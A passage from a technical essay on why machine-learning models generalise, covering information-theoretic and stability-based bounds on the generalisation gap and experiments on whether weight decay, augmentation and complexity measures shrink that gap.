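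As λ falls to zero, the Gibbs posterior approaches ordinary minimisation of the training loss. The bound 1/(2nλ) grows to infinity, but the exact gap in this example rises only to 0.4. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) uses the exact formula to study this limit more generally.

Perlaza and Zou (2024), in *The Method of Gaps*, extend such formulas to other algorithms. They hold the training set fixed and calculate how much the average training loss changes when one distribution over models replaces another. For every Q, the previous section showed that R̂(Q) + λKL(Q‖P) equals λKL(Q‖G) − λ ln Z, where G is the Gibbs posterior. Writing this for Q̄ and for Q_S, subtracting, and averaging over training sets gives

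E[R(W) − R̂(W)] = λ(I(W;S) + E[KL(Q̄‖G)] − E[KL(Q_S‖G)]).

This formula holds for any algorithm, and for any λ and prior that keep the divergences finite. If the algorithm is the Gibbs posterior, the last term is zero and the formula reduces to the one above. For other algorithms, the last term corrects for their distance from the Gibbs posterior.

Perlaza and Zou also develop a version that fixes the model and changes the data distribution. Its reference is a distribution tilted towards examples on which the model has a high loss. They stress that neither version gives a faster way to compute the gap or a new training objective. For instance, the formula above contains Q̄, which the learner does not know.

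### Adding noise

Noise is a more direct way to limit information. Processing can't create information about the training set, so I(W;S) is at most the information that passes through any intermediate step. Xu and Raginsky list several ways to restrict this information, including adding noise to the data, erasing some examples, and rounding or perturbing the trained weights.

At each training step, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics moves the weights along a gradient calculated on a small batch of examples, then adds Gaussian noise of width σ to every weight. Let v be the mean squared distance between the gradient update and its average, given the current weights. By the earlier formula for two Gaussians of equal width, each step reveals at most v/(2σ²) nats about the data.

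Suppose √v and σ are both 0.01. Each step reveals at most half a nat, so 10,000 steps reveal at most 5,000 nats. With 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.22. But in a network with a million weights, the noise at each step has a length of about 10, which is a thousand times the typical variation in the update and could easily ruin training.

Researchers therefore often add the noise only in the proof. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) describes this method for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The proof follows an imaginary noisy copy of the weights and bounds the information in that copy. It then adds a penalty for returning to the real weights. This penalty depends on how the training loss and the expected risk respond to noise. Partohaghighi allows the imaginary noise to adapt to earlier training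 steps, as an adaptive optimiser does, but the bound then generally includes an extra term for comparing different noise shapes. Because the noise exists only in the proof, it does not regularise the model.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, compared information-theoretic bounds with measured generalisation gaps. At each setting, they trained six standard ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured the gap in a capped cross-entropy loss. As the batch size fell, the gap fell but an earlier bound rose. Smaller batches make the updates noisier, which increases the information term, but they also lead to flatter minima, and the earlier bound underestimated the benefit of this flatness.

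Peng and colleagues let the imaginary perturbation depend on everything in the training run, including the data and the final weights, so it can be large in directions where the loss is flat and small where the loss is sharp. They report that the resulting bound was only a few per cent above the measured gap. It also tracked the gap as they varied the batch size, the learning rate and the strength of weight decay, while some earlier bounds did not reflect the improvement from stronger weight decay.

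The information term contributes little to this accuracy. Peng and colleagues note that it almost vanishes and that most of the bound comes from the penalty for the perturbation. This penalty depends on the gradient of the expected risk, which they estimated from validation data. A learner with validation data could estimate the gap directly, so the bound is more useful for studying why the gap changes than for predicting it.

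Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the examples, can also reduce how much information the model retains about the originals. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) bound the generalisation gap using three terms. These are the difference between the original and augmented data distributions, the information the model retains about the original examples, and its sensitivity to the particular alterations. Rotating images by larger angles can reduce what the model retains about each original, but it also moves the training data further from the data the model will be used on. Their analysis therefore supports moderate alterations.

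### When the information is infinite

A deterministic algorithm with continuous weights can have infinite mutual information and still have a small gap. In the mean-estimation example, replacing the random draw from the Gibbs posterior with the posterior's mean leaves the gap at 0.333 but raises I(W;S) from 0.408 nats to infinity. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) attributes the problem to the infinite information in even one continuous data point. Threshold classifiers generalise well because their VC dimension is 1, but earlier work cited in that paper shows that any algorithm that always picks a threshold with zero training error has unbounded mutual information in the worst case.

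*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) measures the information that the model W contains about each training example zᵢ separately, rather than about the whole training set S. For a loss between 0 and 1, its bound is the average over i of √(I(W;zᵢ)/2), which is never larger than the original bound when the examples are independent. If W is the mean of 100 independent Gaussian numbers, I(W;S) is infinite, and so is the original bound. But W contains only about 0.005 nats of information about any one of the numbers, so the new bound is 0.05.

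Steinke and Zakynthinou instead limit each example's information to one bit. Imagine n pairs of examples, all drawn independently from D. For each pair, a fair coin decides which example goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much W reveals about the coin flips to someone who can see all 2n examples. It is at most n ln 2 nats, and for a loss between 0 and 1 the average gap is at most

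√(2·CMI/n).

An algorithm that reveals 100 of its 10,000 training examples, and nothing about the rest, has a CMI of 69 nats and a bound of 0.12. If an algorithm's output depends only on k examples that it selects, the CMI is at most k ln(2n). For example, an algorithm that sets a threshold at the largest training input with label 1 has k = 1. With 10,000 examples, its CMI is at most 9.9 nats and the bound is 0.045, although I(W;S) is infinite for continuous inputs. If some threshold classifies all the data correctly, the training error is zero, and a sharper bound of 3·CMI/n limits the expected risk to 0.003.

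CMI is hard to estimate for a network with millions of weights, so later versions measure what the model's predictions or losses reveal about the coin flips. Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, explain that using the losses gives a tighter bound than using the predictions, and that using only the difference between the two losses in each pair is tighter still. They also unify many older bounds by choosing the n training examples from a pool of n + m. With m = 1, a calculation covers only n + 1 possible training sets instead of 2ⁿ, though the bound can be looser. As m grows without limit, the bound approaches the original kind of mutual-information bound.

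### Accurate models that must reveal their data

Even when the information is finite, it can be far too large to explain a small gap. Suppose each example z is a vector of d = 64,000 random signs divided by √d, so it has length 1. The loss is ‖w − z‖², and the learner outputs the average of n = 1,000 examples. The average gap is 2/n = 0.002.

The weights nevertheless reveal almost exactly which examples were in the training set. The product w·z is about 1/n = 0.001 for a training example, because z makes up a thousandth of the average. For a new example it averages zero, and in both cases its standard deviation is 1/√(nd) ≈ 0.000125. Given one training example and one new one, anyone with the weights can therefore tell which is which almost without error, so the CMI is close to its maximum and the bound is vacuous. Mutual information depends on how reliably someone can tell training examples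 from new ones, whereas the gap depends on how much their losses differ.

Noise could hide the difference, but it would make the model much less accurate. Hiding a difference of 0.001 in w·z requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.001 in each weight. Over 64,000 weights, this noise adds 0.064 to the expected risk, while the average without noise has an excess risk of 0.001.

Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proves that other learners cannot avoid this problem. The loss and the form of the examples are the same, but the signs may be biased. Every learner whose excess risk falls as 1/√n must then, for some distribution, have a mutual information of at least order d/n^(7/2). The mutual-information bound is therefore at least of order √d/n^(9/4), which grows without limit as d increases, although the gap is at most of order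 1/√n for any d. With n = 1,000, and ignoring constants, this result guarantees a vacuous bound only once d reaches about 30 trillion. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022), by Haghifam and colleagues, constructs a convex problem on which the mutual-information, CMI and PAC-Bayes bounds for ordinary gradient descent stay above a positive constant as n grows, even with added noise, while the true gap shrinks to zero.

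Measuring the loss differences instead of the weights does not solve the problem either. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, studies a class of linear predictors that includes logistic regression with a ridge penalty. The number of examples n is about what the learners need to reach an excess risk of ε, and the dimension d is at least a constant multiple of n. Yueksel proves that for every learner this accurate, there is a distribution on which the loss differences reveal on the order of n bits, so the usual bounds cannot shrink to zero as n grows. The proved constants are far apart, so the theorem shows how the information scales but not its exact value.

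Adding Gaussian noise of width τ to the loss differences reduces the information to order n/(1 + (τ/ε)²), so noise much smaller than ε has little effect. The usual bounds fail because they multiply the information term by the full range of the loss, while the typical loss difference is only about ε. Yueksel shows that scaling by the typical difference gives a bound of the right order. But the typical loss difference is already a bound of that order, without using the information term.

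Peng and colleagues avoid the problem for gradient descent by comparing the trained model with a hypothetical one. For each training example, they average the trained weights over all the values that example could have taken, keeping the other examples fixed. Given those other examples, the averaged model reveals nothing about the example that was varied, so the information term is zero. The bound then depends on how far the trained weights are from this average, and it gives the correct rate of 1/√n for the excess risk. The result comes from stability, because the distance is small if changing one example hardly changes the trained model.

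## How does adding a penalty make the gap smaller?

In the previous sections, we derived penalties from the gap. We can also start from a penalty, such as λ‖w‖², and prove that training with it leaves a small gap. The proof depends on stability, meaning how little the trained model's loss changes when we replace one training example.

### The average gap as the effect of swapping one example

Let A(S) be the model that a training algorithm produces from the sample S. Draw a fresh example z′ from D, pick one of the n training examples zᵢ at random, and let S′ be the sample with z′ in place of zᵢ. Then

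E[R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))] = E[ℓ(A(S′), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)].

The average gap equals the average rise in loss on a training example when we replace that example with a fresh one before training. The first term on the right is the loss of A(S′) on zᵢ, which is new data for A(S′) because it was trained without zᵢ. Since S′ has the same distribution as S, this term has the same average as the expected risk of A(S). The second term is the loss of A(S) on a randomly chosen training example, so it has the same average as the empirical risk.

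Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, prove a version of this identity for algorithms that ignore the order of the examples. It requires independent examples but no assumption about the loss or the class of models. For the best of the 1,000 coin-flip classifiers, the average loss on an example is 0.34 if the example helped select it and 0.5 if not, so the gap is 0.16. For the average of 1,000 random sign vectors, swapping out an example raises the loss on it only from 0.999 to 1.001, so the algorithm is stable even though one can tell from its weights which examples it used.

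Low sensitivity, in this averaged sense, is therefore the same thing as a small average gap. It doesn't guarantee a good model. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that an algorithm that always outputs the same model never overfits, so a useful algorithm has to both fit the data and be stable.

### Why a squared-norm penalty gives stability

Suppose the loss on each example is convex in the weights and has slope at most ρ. Let F(w) = R̂(w) + λ‖w‖² be the objective on S, and let F′ be the same objective on S′. Let ŵ minimise F and ŵ′ minimise F′, and let r be the distance between them. The loss on any example then differs by at most ρr between ŵ and ŵ′. The proof compares F at these two points.

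The penalty makes F curve upwards at least as fast as λ‖w‖² in every direction, because a convex loss cannot curve downwards. Moving a distance r from the minimum therefore raises F by at least λr²:

F(ŵ′) − F(ŵ) ≥ λr².

But F and F′ differ in only one of their n loss terms, and F′(ŵ′) is no higher than F′(ŵ). Replacing F by F′ plus the difference between them gives

F(ŵ′) − F(ŵ) ≤ (1/n)[ℓ(ŵ′, zᵢ) − ℓ(ŵ, zᵢ)] + (1/n)[ℓ(ŵ, z′) − ℓ(ŵ′, z′)].

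Each bracket is at most ρr, so the right-hand side is at most 2ρr/n. Combining the two inequalities gives λr² ≤ 2ρr/n, so r is at most 2ρ/(λn). The loss on zᵢ can then rise by at most ρ times this distance, and by the identity

average gap ≤ 2ρ²/(λn).

Without the penalty, the objective may be almost flat around its minimum, and changing one of its n terms can move the minimum a long way. The penalty's curvature limits this movement, and the number of weights does not appear in the limit. Bousquet and Elisseeff use the curvature of the objectives before and after the change, which halves the limit. The proof does not cover the lasso, because its penalty, the sum of absolute values, has no curvature away from zero.

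It does not cover the squared error either, because the slope of the squared error grows with the error. For nonnegative losses whose gradient changes at a rate of at most κ, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that the average gap is at most 48κ/(λn) times the average training loss, if λ is at least 2κ/n. The training loss appears in the bound because such a loss has a small gradient wherever it is small, so an example that the model fits well has little influence on the weights.

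These limits can be far from the true gap. As λ falls to zero, 2ρ²/(λn) grows without bound, but the exact gap in the ridge regression example never exceeds 0.4.

### Choosing λ

A larger λ improves stability but worsens the fit. To limit the cost, compare ŵ with any fixed model v of norm at most B. Since ŵ minimises the penalised objective,

R̂(ŵ) ≤ R̂(ŵ) + λ‖ŵ‖² ≤ R̂(v) + λB².

The average of R̂(v) is R(v), so adding the limit on the gap gives

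E[R(ŵ)] ≤ R(v) + λB² + 2ρ²/(λn).

The last two terms are equal when λ = (ρ/B)√(2/n), which is also where their sum is smallest. The average expected risk is then at most ρB√(8/n) above that of the best model with norm up to B. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with a convex loss and a squared-norm penalty, ρ = 1 if every input has length at most 1. With B = 1 and n = 10,000, the limits are:

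| λ | Cost in fit, at most | Average gap, at most | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.102 |

The best λ shrinks as 1/√n. Rosasco's bound gave the slower rate n^(−1/4) because its first term was proportional to 1/(λ√n), whereas the corresponding term in the stability bound is proportional to 1/(λn). The formula for λ still contains the unknown B. If the learner assumes B = 1 but the best model has norm 3, the guarantee is 0.141, compared with 0.085 for the right λ.

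At λ = 0.014, the penalty on a model of norm 1 happens to equal the limit on the gap, but the penalty is not an estimate of the gap. A trained model of norm 0.1 would have a penalty of only 0.00014, while the limit on the average gap would still be 0.014. Increasing λ also raises the penalty on any given model but lowers the limit on the gap. In this argument, the penalty's curvature is what limits the gap, and its value is only a drawback.

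All these results concern averages over samples. For a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, Bousquet and Elisseeff use a stronger condition called uniform stability. It requires that deleting one example changes the loss by at most β for every training set and every test example, however unlikely. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, they prove that

R(ŵ) ≤ R̂(ŵ) + 2β + (4nβ + 1)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

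With a squared-norm penalty, β is at most ρ²/(2λn). For n = 10,000, ρ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem bounds the gap by 0.26 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.014, the value that gives the best guarantee on average, the bound is 1.75, which is vacuous. The theorem also can't be applied directly to a classifier's error rate, because β is then 1 if deleting a training example can ever change a prediction, and 0 only if the algorithm ignores its data. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore bound the error rate through a continuous loss.

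### Learning when no class-wide bound holds

For linear models, stability gives no better guarantee than the class-wide bounds. With the same ρ, B and n, and inputs of length at most 1, the Rademacher argument gives a bound of 0.02 on the average excess risk of minimising the training loss over models of norm up to 1, compared with 0.028 from the stability argument. The strongest case for using a penalty comes from problems where class-wide bounds fail.

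Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues construct such a problem in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010). The learner has to locate the centre of a distribution of points in d dimensions, but each example is a point with some of its coordinates hidden. The model w is a vector of norm at most 1, and the loss is the distance between w and the point, counting only the visible coordinates. This loss is convex with slope at most 1.

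Suppose every point is at the origin, and a fair coin decides whether each coordinate of each example is visible. The best model is w = 0, with an expected risk of zero. Each coordinate is hidden in all n examples with probability 2^(−n). If the number of coordinates, d, is greater than 2ⁿ, then with probability above 0.63 at least one coordinate is never visible. A model with a 1 in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere has a training loss of zero, but its loss on a new example is 1 whenever the coordinate is visible, so its expected risk is ½. For 20 examples, this requires about a million coordinates. With infinitely many coordinates, some coordinate stays hidden at every sample size, so no class-wide bound on the gap can fall below ½.

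Here the bad model only ties with the best one on training loss. To make a bad model the unique minimiser, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to the loss that pulls every coordinate of w towards 1, with a strength that halves from each coordinate to the next. This term is 0.01 at w = 0. In infinitely many dimensions, the model with the lowest training loss then has norm 1 and an expected risk of at least ½, however large the sample.

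The stability proof used only the convexity and slope of the loss, so it still applies. With 10,000 examples and λ near 0.014, the penalised learner's average expected risk is within about 0.03 of the best possible. The penalty works because it has a large effect only where the data have almost none. When no example shows a coordinate, only the small added term opposes the penalty, so the weight stays close to zero. The data can easily outweigh the penalty in a coordinate that half the examples show. For example, if every point had a 1 in the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere, the training loss would pull the first weight towards 1 with a slope of about ½, while the penalty would pull it back with a slope of at most 0.028.

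A norm limit fixed in advance cannot replace the penalty in this problem. If every point is at the origin, the limit has to shrink to zero as n grows, because even a small ball contains models that move a hidden coordinate as far as the ball allows. If every point has a 1 in the first coordinate, the limit has to approach 1. No single limit works in both cases, but the same λ does. This goes against the usual explanation that a norm penalty works by restricting the learner to a small class.

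Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that, for bounded losses, a problem is learnable if and only if there is a stable algorithm whose training loss approaches the minimum. Learnable here means that some algorithm's expected risk approaches the best possible at a rate that holds for every distribution. They note that learnability in ordinary classification and regression already requires class-wide bounds that shrink with n, so a failure like the one above cannot occur there.

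By their theorem, a stable algorithm exists, but unstable ones can also learn. In one of their examples, a model is a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1, and its loss is 1 on any number it contains and 0 on any other. The algorithm outputs the empty set if any number occurs twice in the sample, and otherwise outputs the sample itself. If the distribution is continuous, the training loss is 1 and the expected risk is 0, so the gap is −1. Replacing an example in the sample lowers the loss on it from 1 to 0, which is the largest change possible, so the algorithm is as unstable as it can be.

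### Stopping early

Short training runs can limit the gap without any penalty. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) analyse stochastic gradient descent, which at each step picks one training example and moves the weights against the gradient of its loss. They compare two runs with the same starting weights and the same random choices, but with training sets that differ in one example.

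At most steps, both runs pick an example they share. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step is not too large, such a step never moves the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n, the runs pick the example that differs, and a step of size α can then add at most 2αρ to the distance. Summing over the run and multiplying by the slope gives

average gap ≤ (2ρ²/n) × (sum of the step sizes).

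The sum of the step sizes plays the same role as 1/λ in the limit for the penalty. Averaging the weights over the run halves this limit.

Stopping early also worsens the fit, because it leaves the training loss above its minimum. With B = ρ = 1, n = 10,000 and a constant step size of 0.001, the standard upper bound on this excess training loss after T steps is 500/T + 0.0005. For averaged weights, the bound on the generalisation gap is T/10,000,000. The two bounds add up to 0.073 after 7,000 steps, 0.015 after 70,000 and 0.071 after 700,000. Of these three stopping times, 70,000 steps (seven passes through the data) gives the lowest total.

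With a squared-norm penalty, the limit no longer depends on the length of the run. Every step on a shared example shrinks the distance between the two runs by a fixed fraction, which offsets the occasional steps that separate them. Hardt and colleagues show that the limit is then of order ρ²/(λn), where ρ now includes the slope of the penalty. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends this work to momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one.

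### Non-convex losses

The stability identity holds for neural networks, but the proof that a penalty makes them stable doesn't apply to them. A non-convex loss can curve downwards, so a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between two runs by as much as 1 + ακ, where κ is again the bound on how fast the gradient changes. With α = 0.01 and κ = 10, the distance can grow by a factor of up to 1.1 per step, or nearly 14,000 over 100 steps.

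Hardt and colleagues avoid this problem by using step sizes that shrink as 1/t. Training is unlikely to use the changed example early, and by the time it does, the steps are small. For a loss between 0 and 1 with ρ = 1 and n = 10,000, their bound on the gap after ten passes is 0.09 if κ = 1. If κ = 10, it is about 4, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1.

A penalty with λ above κ/2 would restore convexity. For κ = 10, λ would have to exceed 5, which is hundreds of times larger than the 0.014 in the convex example and could make the fit far worse. In the theory, an ordinary amount of weight decay only slows the worst-case growth, so experiments are needed to determine whether it reduces the gap of a real network.

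### Accurate models that are not stable

A model that fits its training data perfectly can still be stable if the labels contain no noise. *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (2026) cites analyses in which the risk falls quickly here because gradient descent is stable. For deep networks that fit the data with the smallest possible weights, *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) gives conditions for stability that involve a layer with a low-rank weight matrix. Without such a layer, the whole network may be unstable even if part of it is stable.

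When labels are noisy, a model that fits every training label cannot be stable. Its training loss is zero, so its gap equals its expected risk, as Sterkenburg and colleagues observe. If noise gives even the best predictor an expected risk of 0.1, the average gap is at least 0.1 at every sample size. By the identity, replacing a training example then raises the loss on that example by at least 0.1 on average. Some of these models still predict almost as well as the best predictor, which is known as benign interpolation, and stability cannot explain why.

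In *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, Katende (2026) studies a stricter kind of sensitivity by following two training runs whose data differ in one example and adding up limits on how much each step can separate their predictions. A small total guarantees a small average gap. But Katende argues that the total cannot be small for some interpolating linear regressions with low excess risk. Replacing one noisy example changes their predictions substantially, but mostly along input directions that are rare in new data, so the average loss barely changes.

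Katende only sketches the proof, and the experiments do not test this claim. They use simulated linear regression with 256 examples and 512 weights. In the runs that varied the step size of gradient descent, the training error was about 0.064, close to the noise variance of 0.0625, so the models did not interpolate. The sensitivity total rose eightfold across these runs, while the test error stayed at about 0.060.

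## Do the regularisers used in practice work by shrinking the gap?

For neural networks, only experiments can show whether a regulariser shrinks the gap. The basic experiment is to train the same network with and without the regulariser and compare both terms of the identity:

change in expected risk = change in training loss + change in gap.

In the ridge regression example, a small penalty helped because it reduced the gap by more than it raised the training error. A regulariser can also help without affecting the gap, by making the training loss easier to minimise. The test error alone does not distinguish these cases.

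The equation shows whether a regulariser reduced the training error or the gap, but not why. Many networks reach zero training error with or without a regulariser. Their gap then equals their test error, so anything that lowers the test error shrinks the gap by the same amount. To find out whether a penalty works because it resembles the gap, we also need to know whether the penalised quantity is larger in networks with larger gaps.

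### Switching regularisers on and off

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers with three common regularisers switched on or off. These were weight decay, data augmentation, and dropout, which sets randomly chosen outputs of a layer to zero during training. Their largest experiment used the Inception V3 network on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In percentage points, the results were:

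| Regularisers | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 40.20 | 39.73 |
| Weight decay | 9.40 | 32.82 | 23.42 |
| Augmentation | 7.67 | 27.05 | 19.38 |
| All three | 7.82 | 22.16 | 14.34 |

Weight decay raised the training error by 8.9 points and cut the gap by 16.3, so the test error fell by 7.4. This is the same trade-off as in ridge regression. Augmentation cut the gap more than weight decay did and raised the training error less. Adding weight decay and dropout to augmentation cut the gap by another 5 points and barely raised the training error.

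Even so, the network with no regularisers classified 59.8% of new images correctly, whereas guessing would get 0.1% right. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisers help but are unlikely to be the fundamental reason networks generalise.

They reached the same conclusion on CIFAR-10, where the training error was at most 0.2% in every run with correct labels. The gap was therefore almost the same as the test error:

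| Network | Random cropping | Test error without weight decay | Test error with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | Yes | 10.69% | 10.95% |
| Small Inception | No | 14.25% | 13.97% |
| Small AlexNet | Yes | 20.34% | 18.78% |
| Small AlexNet | No | 23.93% | 22.64% |
| Three hidden layers | No | 47.61% | 46.65% |
| One hidden layer | No | 49.49% | 49.61% |

Weight decay changed the test error by at most 1.6 points and twice raised it slightly. Random cropping, a form of augmentation, lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Architecture mattered far more, as the best and worst networks trained without regularisers differed by 35 points.

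Zhang and colleagues also replaced every label with a random one. With no explicit regularisers and the same training settings, the CIFAR-10 networks still fitted at least 99.3% of the training labels, but their test error was about 90%, the same as guessing. Changing only the labels therefore raised the small Inception network's gap from 14 points to 90. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

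Regularisers did not reliably prevent this memorisation. On ImageNet with random labels, Inception V3 fitted 95.2% of the training labels without regularisers, 87.8% with weight decay, and 91.2% with weight decay and dropout. The small AlexNet was an exception, because it failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on. A strength of weight decay that cuts the gap by 16 points on real labels can thus leave a gap of nearly 88 points on random ones. (What this implies for generalisation bounds is a separate question.)

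*Do deep nets really need weight decay and dropout?* (2018) followed up these experiments and found that augmentation alone can achieve the gains usually credited to weight decay and dropout. It argues that augmentation is a different category of method because it does not reduce the model's effective capacity. If so, a method can shrink the gap without restricting which functions the network can represent.

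### Do complexity measures track the gap?

If a norm penalty works because the norm is a proxy for the gap, networks with larger norms should have larger gaps. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this for more than 40 complexity measures. They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each, including depth, learning rate and weight decay. Repeat runs and a second data set brought the total above 10,000. They stopped each run when the training cross-entropy reached 0.01, so differences in expected risk came almost entirely from the gap.

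They compared rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if a measure puts every pair of networks in the same order as the gap, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it always reverses the order. The table shows the results for all the networks, and for groups of networks that differed only in weight decay:

| Measure | All networks | Only weight decay varied |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound, based on the largest singular value of each layer | −0.54 | −0.07 |
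| Distance from the initial weights | −0.26 | −0.67 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Path norm, which combines products of weights along paths through the network | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The norm of the weights, which weight decay penalises, ordered about 54% of pairs correctly. Sharpness ordered about 74% correctly. Sharpness is high if a small change to the weights, relative to their size, can push the training error above 10%.

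The last column concerns weight decay. When Jiang and colleagues ranked networks by the strength of weight decay, in the order expected to help, the coefficient was 0.74. Stronger weight decay went with a smaller gap, but the norm of the final weights hardly reflected the difference. The sharpness measure tracked the difference about as well as the strength of weight decay did.

Such a correlation does not show that minimising the measure would reduce the gap. Jiang and colleagues chose not to test the measures by adding them to the training loss, because a failure would be hard to interpret. The penalty might make the loss too difficult to minimise, or the training algorithm might already limit the same quantity. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) turned the ranking task into a public contest and suggested that a differentiable measure might also serve as a regulariser.

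Averages can also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as depth, and tested whether each of 24 measures predicted which setting had the larger gap. The paper excluded pairs whose gaps were too close to tell apart. In about 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it was wrong with every random seed.

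Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though some norm-based bounds occasionally rose when the gap fell. Norm-based measures did best at predicting the effect of the learning rate, and none of the measures reliably predicted the effects of width and depth. A measure may still work in a limited range of settings, but these failures make it risky to use any of the 24 as a general substitute for the gap.

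Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures are fragile, meaning that a small change in training greatly alters them but barely affects the test error. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. On small training sets, switching the optimiser from stochastic gradient descent with momentum to Adam reduced the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought it back above 100,000, and the test error hardly changed in either case.

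One of the PAC-Bayes measures was less sensitive to the optimiser, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, where the networks' errors were very different. Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training labels. This bound tracked the difficulty of the data, but it depends little on how the network was trained, so it can't show what weight decay does.

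Zhang and Louis accept the objection that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, since optimisers can select different functions. But they reply that a measure should not change by orders of magnitude when the predictions stay the same. In *Flatness After All?* (2025), the trace of the Fisher information matrix, a common measure of curvature, had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the generalisation gap.

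### Penalising the gap itself

Viallard, Emonet and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures*, used norms as penalties and compared them with an ideal penalty, the gap itself. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST with the objective

βR̂(w) + (1 − β)Ω(w).

For any β above 0, this ranks models in the same order as R̂(w) + λΩ(w) with λ = (1 − β)/β. They tried five choices of Ω: the squared norm of the weights, the path norm, a norm based on the product of the layers' norms, and two measures of distance from the initial weights. In the ideal case, Ω was the absolute difference between the test loss and the training loss. They trained with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, so that each trained network was approximately a draw from a Gibbs distribution, and calculated a PAC-Bayes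 guarantee for it.

When the penalty was the gap, the test error fell rapidly as β rose from 0 to 0.3, and the guarantee stayed close to the test error, so the network could learn well even when the gap had more than twice the weight of the training loss. With norm penalties, by contrast, the test error fell only when β was at least 0.7 (λ at most about 0.43). The guarantee also moved further from the test error as the test error fell, unless half the data was used to learn a prior. With the squared norm, the test error stayed high because the algorithm failed to minimise the objective.

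Some of this contrast is due to units. The loss gap cannot exceed 1, while a norm can be far larger, so the same β can give a norm much more influence. The ideal penalty also uses test data that a learner does not have. When the gap is positive and λ = 1, the objective is the test loss. The comparison shows how a perfect substitute would behave, without showing that a usable one exists.

In a second experiment, Viallard and colleagues first trained a network ŵ by stochastic gradient descent. They then sampled a network w near it, favouring networks with a similar value of some measure f. With uniform prior weights and a random network w′ drawn from the prior, their bound on the KL divergence between the training error and the expected error is

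kl(R̂(w)‖R(w)) ≤ |f(w′) − f(ŵ)| − |f(w) − f(ŵ)| + ln(8√n/δ²)/n.

For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.0002, so the bound depends almost entirely on how f differs between the trained and random networks. Suppose w has a training error of 2% and the same value of f as ŵ. The bound on its error is then about 4.7% if f differs by 0.01 between ŵ and w′, and above 99% if f differs by 5.

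A random network does equally badly on training and test data, so its gap is close to zero. The trained network's gap was also small, and using the true gap as f gave a tight bound. All five norms gave vacuous bounds, even when the sampled networks had low test error.

Viallard and colleagues then trained another neural network to predict the gap from a classifier's weights. For each data set, they trained classifiers 5,000 times with different amounts of training data, saving the weights and the measured gap after every pass. Using the predicted gap as f gave guarantees close to those from the true gap, without a prior learned from data.

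A tight bound does not by itself show that f predicts the gap, because a measure that was zero for every network would also make the difference vanish. However, sampling with such a measure would not favour accurate networks, and the networks sampled with the learned predictor were accurate. The method is still far from a general regulariser, because the predictor was specific to one small architecture and its performance changed drastically with the settings used to train it.

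### Different norms, same predictions

Viallard and colleagues explain the norms' failure with a rescaling argument. A hidden unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v computes v·max(0, ux). Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves every prediction, and therefore the gap, unchanged. But if both weights start at 1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to 100.01. No function of that sum can equal the gap, because networks with the same gap can have many different norms.

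This change does not affect the path norm, because the path norm depends on the product uv. But multiplying the whole last layer by 10 increases the path norm without changing the label the network predicts. Dziugaite and colleagues similarly note that rescaling the learned weights of a support vector machine would change a norm-based bound but not the error rate.

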